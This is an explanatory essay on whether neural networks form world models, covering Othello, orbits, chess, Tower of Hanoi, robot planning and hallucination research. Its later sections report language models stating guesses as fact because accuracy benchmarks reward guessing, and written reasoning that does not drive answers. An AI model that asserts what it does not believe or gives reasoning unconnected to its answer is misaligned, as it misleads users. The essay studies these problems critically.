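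The same kind of network learned something close to Newton's account or Kepler's, depending on how much of the past it could see. The researchers built in the general assumption that the next state depends only on the recent past, but not the law of gravity. That is far less than the hand-written rules of Cyc, although Sutton might still object to it, and people can choose such an assumption without knowing the law in advance. Earlier work that Vafa and colleagues cite also recovered the law of gravitation from a neural network, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the network.

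The Kepler-like network also predicted orbits better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two. A developer who chose between the networks by prediction error would have picked the one without an accurate representation of gravity. That choice would be fine for predicting orbits but poor for working out how the Earth would move if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

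Liu and colleagues relied on probes to establish that the network represented the force. Their setup was also simpler than Vafa and colleagues', with one interval between observations instead of two. A more demanding test would be to train the Newton-like network on a new task, such as predicting forces from a few examples, and see whether it extends the law correctly.

### Predicting what happens next in text

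Environments in which both the actions and their results are written in words are closer to what language models usually do than board games and orbits are. A record of someone acting in such an environment alternates between states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Zhu points out that a network that learns to predict the next token of this record learns how to behave by predicting each action from what came before, and also learns a world model by predicting the state that follows each action.

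Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, tested how well language models predict the states of five text environments: household tasks, science experiments, a text adventure, a shopping website and a collection of software tools. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's real response exactly.

The researchers first gave existing models instructions but no examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted 65 per cent of the responses in the household environment and 57 per cent in the science one. With three examples, it reached 77 and 73 per cent. The researchers take such gains as evidence that the models already contain information about how these environments work. The gains may also come partly from learning the expected wording. Without examples, GPT-5 scored only 13 per cent in the science environment, well below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini.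 Its score rose to 49 per cent with three examples, which are unlikely to have taught it that much about science.

The researchers then trained two small open models directly on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for the better of the prompted models and for one of the trained models.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
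|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| Science experiments | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| Text adventure | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| Shopping website | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| Software tools | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The low figures for the text adventure and the software tools partly reflect the strict marking, since an environment can describe the same state in more than one way. In the household and science environments, the researchers also gave the model a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see. In the others, the model had to infer what was hidden.

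Predicting one response is easier than keeping a long simulation consistent. To test long simulations, Li, Wang and colleagues let agents carry out whole tasks inside the trained model and then repeated the same actions in the real environment. For the household tasks, the repeated actions succeeded 96 per cent as often as actions the agents chose in the real environment. The figures were 91 per cent for the science tasks and 92 per cent for the text adventure, but only 67 per cent for the shopping website, where a search could return almost anything.

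The simulations were accurate enough to be useful. When GPT-4o checked actions against the world model before taking them, its results on the shopping website improved by 5.5 per cent. An agent that began its reinforcement learning with world-model training improved by 15 per cent on the science tasks.

These results support the view that a language model can learn a good world model by prediction. They are weaker evidence about what ordinary chatbots already contain, because the best figures come from models trained specifically to predict the effects of actions. Zhu calls this training "explicit world modeling", although only the training goal is explicit and the resulting world model is still implicit.

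### What counts as having a model

Whether these systems "have" a world model depends partly on the standard. The most lenient one is that a probe can decode the state from the activations, but meeting it may mean little. A probe could read the force from Liu and colleagues' long-context network with an R² of about 0.9, even though the network seems to have predicted by fitting ellipses. This isn't surprising, because the shape of an orbit and the planet's place on it largely determine the force. As Vafa and colleagues point out, a probe may be able to recover many different descriptions of the world from a network's activations, and probing doesn't show which of them the network uses.

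Editing a network's activations gets closer to an answer, and it is the main reason to take seriously the claim that Othello-GPT has an internal model of the board. Richens and colleagues warn that this method risks circular reasoning, because expecting a network to adapt sensibly to an edit assumes that it already has a causal model. The warning seems too strong for Othello-GPT. The researchers who edited its activations didn't have to assume that its moves would change to suit the edited board, since the network could have carried on as before or produced nonsense.

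However, researchers disagree about how the network computes the board. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found a "bag of heuristics" in an Othello network, meaning many separate rules of thumb rather than one coherent procedure. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, this wouldn't matter as long as the rules produce the right board and the network uses it. But rules of thumb are more likely to fail in positions unlike those in the training games.

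Vafa and colleagues therefore prefer to test how a network generalises. In their Othello experiment, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 labelled positions, and looked at the labels it gave to other positions. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If the network represents positions by their boards, it should give two such sequences the same label, and over many random labellings it should often give different labels to different boards. A perfect network would score 1 on both measures, and one that gave uninformative answers would score 0.

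A network that chose legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. It was worse at telling different boards apart when they allowed the same next moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). When the researchers trained a similar network to draw the whole board, it often put some discs in the wrong place but still got the legal moves right, so it had recovered enough of the board for the task it was originally trained on.

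Another result from the same experiments is more favourable to learned models. The researchers trained networks to identify which colour had more discs on the board, a task that has little to do with legal moves. The network that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for an identical one that started from random weights. Its earlier training had evidently given it useful information about the board, even though it didn't reliably use that information when it had only 100 examples to learn from.

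For honesty, the network has to use what it represents, since otherwise the representation isn't a belief. Othello-GPT does this in the positions where researchers edited its internal board. To reason about unfamiliar situations, a network also has to generalise correctly, and learned models have a much more mixed record on this. Marcus is right that accurate output is poor evidence of a sound model, as the taxi and orbit networks show. But their failures don't support a general claim that networks trained to predict can't form one, since the Othello network trained on random games did, and the orbit network came much closer to Newton's law after a few changes to its training.

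The Othello experiments also make the distinction between implicit and explicit models less clear. With the right probe, someone can change how the network represents a single square, much as they could edit a single entry in an explicit model. But the researchers could train that probe only because they knew the rules and could calculate the true board after every move. Nobody has an equivalent record for everything a language model has learned.

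## Whether reasoning is reliable without an explicit model

A network may represent a game board correctly in most positions and still get an important one wrong. Longer chains of reasoning have more chances for such errors, and one error can invalidate every later step. Marcus's main example is chess, where an ordinary program can check whether each move is legal.

### Chess with and without a board

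Whether a chess move is legal depends on where the other pieces are. A queen can't pass through a knight, and a pawn between its own king and an enemy queen can't move if that would expose the king. Legality can also depend on earlier moves. A king that has moved can't castle, even if it has returned to its original square. A player who has only the list of moves so far must work all of this out.

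Marcus points out that the opening of a chess game is a poor test. White's first move can lead to only 20 positions, and the standard continuations appear so often in print that a network can repeat them from memory. By the middle of the game there are billions of possibilities, and he finds that language models then lose track of the game and start to make illegal moves.

In 2025 Marcus cited the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who had tested chess play by o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models (language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering). Acher reported that neither could keep to legal moves, and that he had forced o3 into illegal ones after four and six moves. In one game, o3 tried to capture a knight with a pinned pawn. ChatGPT also correctly told Marcus that a queen can't jump over a knight, but a reader sent him a game in which its queen did so.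 Since ChatGPT could state the rule, it had either lost track of the knight or failed to apply the rule, but the illegal move alone doesn't show which.

*ChessArena* (2025) tested more directly whether models can track where the pieces are. Models played "blindfold", without being shown the board, and in a separate experiment had to reconstruct the position. Most did badly. The reasoning models at least tried to rebuild the board, but only o3 did so satisfactorily. Acher had led o3 into illegal moves within a few turns, though he may have been looking for positions that would cause such errors.

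In *LLM Chess* (2025), models could ask for the current position and a list of legal moves on every turn, so they didn't need to track the board themselves. Even so, only the most powerful reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. With low reasoning effort, o3 reached a rating of 758, which is beginner level. Results also varied widely with the format of the prompt and the conversation, which should make little difference to a system that works out its moves from the position.

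Supplying the current board helps a player make legal moves more than it helps them play well, because playing well also requires keeping track of possible future positions. To see that a sacrifice wins in four moves, the player must update an imagined board several times without error, and the supplied board shows only the starting position.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) measures this kind of calculation. Models receive 100 new positions in a standard text notation and get credit only for the best move. The games behind the puzzles began with six random moves by each side, so memorised openings help little. At the test's release that December, no frontier model solved as many as 40 per cent of the puzzles. Five human players, most of them strong amateurs, solved between 40 and 75 per cent of samples of 20 puzzles that were slightly harder than the full set.

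The 2026 evidence on legal moves is weaker. *ChessBench* (2026), a July summary of one benchmark, reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8 to 73 per cent, and concludes that the model lacks an adequate internal board. Claude itself wrote the summary, which is a reason for caution, and the conclusion goes too far. Choosing from a list requires no knowledge of the board, yet the model still failed about a quarter of the time, so some of its errors probably have another cause, such as writing moves in the wrong format.

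In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti changed one rule of chess to test whether two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reason about the game or remember it. In atomic chess, a capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. They chose positions where familiar patterns mislead and measured how much each model's moves reduced its chance of winning. The average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules as under standard rules in the same positions. More reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. Memorised patterns would explain this result, but a human player new to atomic chess would presumably also make more mistakes, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret without a human comparison.

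A learned model can support excellent play when the system is trained to play. Sereda's *LLMs and path autonomy* describes how DeepMind's MuZero matched the strength of its predecessor, AlphaZero, without being given the rules. It learned a model of how games develop and used it to search possible continuations. MuZero received the real board before each move, but the future positions it considered existed only as activations in its network. Language models' poor results at chess are therefore evidence about systems trained mainly on text, and they don't show that reliable chess requires a hand-written board at every stage.

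### Apple's puzzles

Playing chess well requires both keeping track of the position and finding good moves. Some puzzles test almost only the first ability, because the solution method is well known. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or 7 for three disks and 255 for eight.

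In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on this puzzle and three others. In one, red and blue checkers have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. In another, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The last involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers made each puzzle larger in steps, gave each model 25 attempts at every size and checked every move with a simulator.

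On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the reasoning models approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The models only had to follow the algorithm and remember how far they had got, which suggests that they struggled to keep an accurate record over many steps. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but usually went wrong by the fourth move of an 11-move river crossing. The researchers suggest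 this may be because larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test itself caused much of the collapse. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted every attempt at those cases as a failure. They have since dropped those cases, but reply that most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

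Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short. One wrote that it would stop listing moves "to avoid making this too long". But by Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for a full solution with about 12 disks, well beyond the number at which accuracy collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Stopping early can't explain a wrong move in the part the model did write.

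A more serious difficulty is that the marking fails a whole attempt for one wrong move, so a small error rate per move becomes a large failure rate over many moves. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would then solve five disks about 86 per cent of the time, seven disks 53 per cent, eight disks 28 per cent and ten disks less than 1 per cent. Its performance would appear to collapse as disks were added, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

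A fixed error rate doesn't fully account for Apple's results either, because the first mistake shouldn't then come earlier when there are more disks. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it made more than 100 correct moves with 10. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output didn't prevent its collapse.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, though he admits he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools on purpose. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to assess the students. Their result and Lawsen's are compatible, because the models knew the method and could write it down exactly but couldn't carry it out reliably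 for hundreds of steps. That unreliability may not matter much to someone who can run the program.

Marcus stands by the Apple paper. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he dismisses Lawsen's comment as an error-ridden joke written by an AI. Lawsen does credit Claude with most of the writing, but that doesn't affect the comment's point about unsolvable puzzles, which was correct.

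Newer models may no longer have this problem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who calls Apple's results wrong and attributes them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue", and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, thinks newer models can handle larger problems before they fail, though the improvement is uneven, and that most of the time they still haven't learned the algorithm. Someone could test this by adding disks until the models fail, then checking whether a model that is right for 12 disks makes the same kind of moves for 14.

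### A robot with three blocks

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared a neurosymbolic system with π₀, a vision-language-action model, on a version of the Tower of Hanoi for a simulated robot arm. The puzzle used numbered blocks on three platforms instead of disks on pegs. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

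π₀ received further training on 300 recorded episodes, half of them complete solutions with three blocks. The neurosymbolic system had only 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves and no example of a solved puzzle. From these demonstrations and labels added by people, a logic program derived explicit symbolic rules for when each action is possible and what it changes. To solve a puzzle, a conventional planner uses these rules to find the sequence of moves, and small neural networks carry out each move.

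The researchers also tested a second version of π₀ that received the correct plan one instruction at a time.

| | π₀ alone | π₀ with correct plan | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move (% success) | 87.0 | 59.6 | 99.0 |
| Three blocks (% success) | 34 | 0 | 95 |
| Four blocks (% success) | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

The middle column shows that π₀ did no better when given a correct plan, so Marcus's claim that these results support symbolic planning is hard to accept as it stands. Duggan and colleagues say π₀ failed mainly because of inaccurate movements and missed grasps.

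The success rates for one move are almost enough to explain the results with three blocks. A solution takes seven moves. A system that succeeds at each one 87 per cent of the time, independently, will complete all seven about 38 per cent of the time, close to the 34 per cent that π₀ achieved. The same calculation gives 93 per cent for the neurosymbolic system and 3 per cent for π₀ with a plan, against the 95 and 0 per cent in the table. So the three systems could have planned equally well and still produced roughly these figures. (The calculation assumes that every move is equally hard, which is probably not quite true.)

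The four-block puzzle takes fifteen moves. At 87 per cent success per move, π₀ would have about a 12 per cent chance of solving it, but it failed all 50 times. Both versions of π₀ seemed to carry out the movements for three blocks. The first block should have gone to the middle platform, but even the version with the correct instructions kept taking it to the right-hand one, as it had in training. The neurosymbolic system was not tied to the three-block sequence because its planner works out a new sequence for each puzzle.

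Explicit structure may also have made the movements easier to learn, because each of the small networks handles one kind of step and receives only the positions of the objects involved, relative to the gripper. This division of labour also helps explain the system's lower energy use. Training took 34 minutes, compared with more than a day and a half for π₀, and solving the three-block puzzle used about a tenth of the energy.

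The comparison has several limits. Marcus himself notes that the neurosymbolic system is purpose-built, and he would prefer a general one that could work out what each situation needs. π₀, by contrast, can learn many tasks from demonstrations without anyone labelling their states. The researchers also kept a default setting in π₀'s training software that was meant for a different kind of data, but when they switched it off, the overall pattern stayed the same.

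Further training might also close much of the gap. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to another vision-language-action model and raised its success rate on a set of long household-style tasks from 17.3 to 97.6 per cent. Unlike the four-block puzzle, those tasks don't require the robot to work out a new sequence under strict rules, so the result is more relevant to π₀'s clumsy movements than to its failure to adapt.

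Other experiments separate planning from movement more clearly. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a vision-language model either wrote a plan itself or described the scene in symbols and left the planning to a search program. Planning by search did much better in every setting, including the Tower of Hanoi. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), fairly small models with an explicit state and explicit rules outperformed larger models that chose actions directly from images. The rules blocked impossible actions during planning, so the network didn't have to work out at every step which actions were possible.

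These tasks all suit symbols well because a short list of rules covers everything that matters. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) are trying the approach on clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments, which are messier tasks. Their system keeps a graph of which steps depend on which and a record of what it has finished.

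### The argument over Claude Code

The most widely used hybrids are coding agents. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a language model writes and edits software by reading files, running commands and looking at the results. After its source code leaked, Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that its central file has 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, and that much of it is ordinary IF-THEN logic. He concluded that Claude Code is neurosymbolic, that it is better because of this, not because of scaling, and that it vindicates what he has argued for 25 years.

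The obvious objection is that Marcus has loosened his standard for what counts as neurosymbolic. One reader replied that chatbots have had symbolic parts almost from the start, because OpenAI checked GPT-3's text for objectionable content by simple string matching. Nearly all software contains conditional statements. If surrounding a language model with such code makes it neurosymbolic, the word covers almost every AI product, and few people ever denied that those would contain ordinary code. Marcus's older claim was that reliable reasoning needs an explicit world model, and 486 branch points are not a world model.

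He partly concedes this. Combining neural networks with symbols was only the first of four steps in his 2020 roadmap, and he says the other three are still to come. So by his own account, Claude Code doesn't yet have the world models he is asking for.

Marcus could have made a better argument from the files that Claude Code works on. He already counts a word processor's document and file system as part of its world model. A coding agent's project files persist between steps, and anyone can open and edit them. The agent can reread a function instead of reconstructing it from memory, and it can run tests on the computer to check whether the program works. This gives the model a lasting memory, exact execution and a check on its work, all of which the language models lacked in chess and in Apple's puzzles.

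Measuring how much the surrounding program contributes to Claude Code requires changing the software while keeping the model the same. Marcus doesn't give such a comparison, and the number of lines in the program doesn't show how much it contributes. Like Marcus, Kambhampati credits the software. He told Quanta Magazine that the best reasoning models work partly because ordinary programs often guide and check their output, and Melanie Mitchell made the same point.

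But the model matters too. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Asked whether a proof-checking program had helped, Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a person would, and that people don't use one. Duggan and colleagues gave three models the same pictures and instructions and asked for a Tower of Hanoi plan. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan 84 per cent of the time, while the other two, both much smaller, never produced a valid one. Neither result is about Claude Code, but they make it unlikely that its symbolic parts explain all of its success.

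Kambhampati favours a hybrid he calls LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a solution, a symbolic program checks it, and the model tries again if the check fails. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs for a program to verify. In this design, the guarantee comes from the checker, so it matters less whether the model's own reasoning was sound.

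### When a model writes its own notes and programs

Suppose a language model playing chess writes a short program that records what is on each of the 64 squares and updates the record after every move. That record is an explicit world model, and the language model built it though no programmer decided in advance that it should.

Lawsen's Tower of Hanoi program is explicit and exact, but it contains a method for solving the puzzle rather than a model of the pegs. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top. It can print all 32,767 moves for 15 disks without storing where any disk is. Exact execution was enough to fix the failure Apple had found, at least in this puzzle.

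Written notes can serve a similar purpose. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes a network that solves the Tower of Hanoi by writing out a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. It takes the top task off the list, such as "move three disks to the right-hand peg", and replaces it with smaller tasks until only single moves remain. For eight disks, the list never needs more than 15 entries, although the solution has 255 moves. The list records the network's progress, so the network doesn't have to store it internally.

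The reasoning that chatbots write in ordinary prose is a less dependable record. When Kambhampati's group replaced correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer, according to Quanta Magazine. Another group found that 30 to 60 per cent of the written steps in several open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. A model could therefore write down a chess position, accurately or not, and choose its move in some other way. Changing one piece in the written position would show whether the model relies on it, much as researchers edited the board inside Othello-GPT. If the next move doesn't change when it should, the model isn't using the written board as a world model.

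A program that the model runs is more trustworthy in this respect because the output does depend on what the program stores. But the program can still be wrong. If the model writes the castling rule incorrectly, the program will repeat the mistake in every game.

Marcus wants a general system that works out what each occasion needs, and a language model that writes a simulator when it has to play a game comes close to that. Sutton could also cite this model in support of his view, because nobody built the board into it and it learned to write simulators through training. They would still disagree about whether to let the model choose when to write one. A model may skip the simulator when it needs it, whereas developers can make a surrounding program check every move.

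That solution depends on having something to check against, such as the full list of legal moves in a chess position. No program can produce a similar list of every true sentence about Harry Shearer. Communications of the ACM reports that the tools in Kambhampati's design have to be tuned to each application and are a poor fit for chatbots, which people can ask about anything. Chatbots usually consult a store of documents instead. The documents are explicit, but the system finds them by comparing long lists of numbers that represent meanings, and it may retrieve the wrong one when several are similar.

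## Why language models state falsehoods

A chatbot with no document to consult answers from its weights, and it may give an answer even when the weights don't contain one. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

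Marcus would say that the network has no stable record of the date and so makes one up from similar text. Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, agree that such facts are often missing, but they ask why the model gave a date instead of saying that it didn't know. They argue that a model may have a usable estimate of its own uncertainty and still guess, because the tests that developers rely on reward guessing.

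Both explanations can apply to the same answer, but only the second raises a question of honesty. If a model assigns a date a probability of 1 in 365 and still states it as fact, it is asserting something it doesn't believe.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues prove that a network trained only to predict text will usually make some errors, even if every statement in its training text is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with classifying statements as valid or false. In their imagined classification test, half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random.

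Any language model can take this test. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. An examiner counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as false otherwise. If c is the share of statements that this procedure misclassifies, and g is the probability that the model writes something false, then

g ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration at the threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text. If the total were too high, lowering those probabilities together would reduce the training loss, so training tends to close the gap.

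The factor of 2 arises because false statements make up half the test. A false statement that the examiner wrongly accepts therefore adds at least 1/|E| to g but only 1/(2|E|) to c. The examiner may also wrongly reject true statements to which the model assigns little probability. A calibrated model assigns the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. When few of the possible statements are true, most of that probability goes to false ones.

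Suppose a network has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 false dates, the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the examiner rejects them all. The examiner is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate c is ½. Since δ is zero here, the theorem gives the network an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The network's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

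A network that always wrote "I don't know" would never make an error, but it would have a large δ because real text contains birthdays. But a low δ is a weak condition. A network that gave every possible text the same probability would meet it, so the theorem doesn't show that a network can tell its good guesses from its bad ones.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate to the share of them that appear only once in the training text. They draw on a method Alan Turing devised for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of a collector's butterflies belong to species she has caught only once, about a fifth of her future catches will probably be new species. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, that is a sign that many others are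 missing from it. A network can memorise a birthday it has seen once, so its errors may fall mostly on birthdays it has never seen.

If s is the share of one-off facts among N training statements, then with at least 99 per cent probability

g ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 100 million statements about birthdays, a fifth of them one-offs, and δ equal to zero, a network would give a wrong date at least 18 per cent of the time. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved a similar result that didn't allow for questions or for the answer "I don't know".

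This weakens the argument for an explicit store, because a database built from the same text would lack the same birthdays. It would avoid giving wrong dates only by returning no entry.

Books and articles, by contrast, usually appear in many places, such as publishers' pages, CVs and other people's references, so few of them are likely to be one-offs. The theorem therefore sets no useful minimum on the error rate for them, and it can't explain why invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the work published in Nature, suggest that the network itself may be the cause. They say it is less reliable than a database of titles compiled from its own training data. Marcus said something similar about the invented books in the Chicago Sun-Times.

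### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers could use later training to teach a network to say "I don't know", but most tests give them little reason to. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

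They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60 per cent sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary accuracy grading, where mistakes cost nothing, it expects 0.6 and should guess. In fact, under accuracy grading it should guess however small its chance of being right.

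The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on the rest. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, by two points. But if a right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention scores 0, o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model −4. Under that rule, a model that declined every question would score 0, higher than both.

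Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that many school examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in each question and adopting this practice in the main benchmarks. If the penalty is unstated, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single level of caution suits every test. But people seldom tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers, and the right threshold varies with the question. For example, a wrong figure for a lift's maximum load is worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

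### How well models judge their own uncertainty

The reward explanation works only if models have some signal of when they are likely to be wrong, and there is good evidence that they do. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were right. Afterwards, they matched less well. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) blames training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

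The 2026 paper contains further evidence from a rerun of the SimpleQA comparison. With no instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 37 per cent of the questions and got 43 per cent of those right. When the prompt told it to guess, it answered nearly all of the questions, but its right answers rose only from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent of the total. If its earlier answers stayed the same, it got only about 9 per cent of the previously declined questions right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

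Kalai and colleagues also tested a check on four frontier models. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 per cent of the questions, while its right answers fell from 71 to 61 per cent. Wrong answers also fell by about two-thirds for GPT-5 and Grok 4, and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Marcus had complained that ChatGPT might give Harry Shearer different nationalities on different days. This check treats such inconsistency as a sign that an answer may be wrong. All four models scored lower on accuracy alone with the check, so a developer who wanted to top a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would leave it out.

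The same experiment counts against a purely reward-based explanation. In some runs, the question stated that abstaining would earn 75 or 90 per cent of the credit for a right answer, which gives a model the same incentive to abstain as a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. Without the check, all four models answered so often that they would have scored higher by never answering. Either the models estimate their own uncertainty poorly, or years of accuracy grading have left them with a habit of answering that an instruction can't override. Training a model under the new scoring rule might show which explanation is right, but Kalai and colleagues changed only the prompts.

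### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that the test has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

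The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right, not among all questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports a rate of 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, which was wrong on about 40 per cent of all questions. The table's full split is calculated from the published scores, so the figures may be off by a point or so.

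| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Unanswered (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 33 | 24 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning effort) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (highest effort) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |

The first two models date from late 2025. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in Artificial Analysis's results from spring 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate in its results from the autumn. Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Opus 4.5, but because it had more right answers, not because it abstained more. When it didn't have the right answer, it was more likely than Opus 4.5 to give a wrong one. (The test has since moved to version 1.1, so comparisons over time are approximate.)

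GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in the autumn results, 44 against Fable 5.1's 43, but was not among the three most accurate entries. The third most accurate got 65 per cent of the questions right, so Astra got at most about 21 per cent wrong and left at least about 14 per cent unanswered. It apparently scored highest by leaving more questions unanswered.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate is not impressive on its own. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in the autumn results, at 1 per cent. OpenAI points out that it may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one with limited ability has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

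### Errors when the facts are in view

Language models can state falsehoods even when the question contains the information needed to answer it. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The network receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

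Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, test for errors of this kind. As in their earlier definition of hallucination, they judge answers against a reference world, here the exact state of a small environment. They use three kinds of environment:

- Gridworlds, which are maps of rooms containing objects, doors, fires and floods (839 questions).
- Chess positions, which they reach by playing random legal moves from real puzzles (350 questions).
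- Records of an AI agent's work at a computer terminal, typically 30,000 to 60,000 characters long (529 questions).

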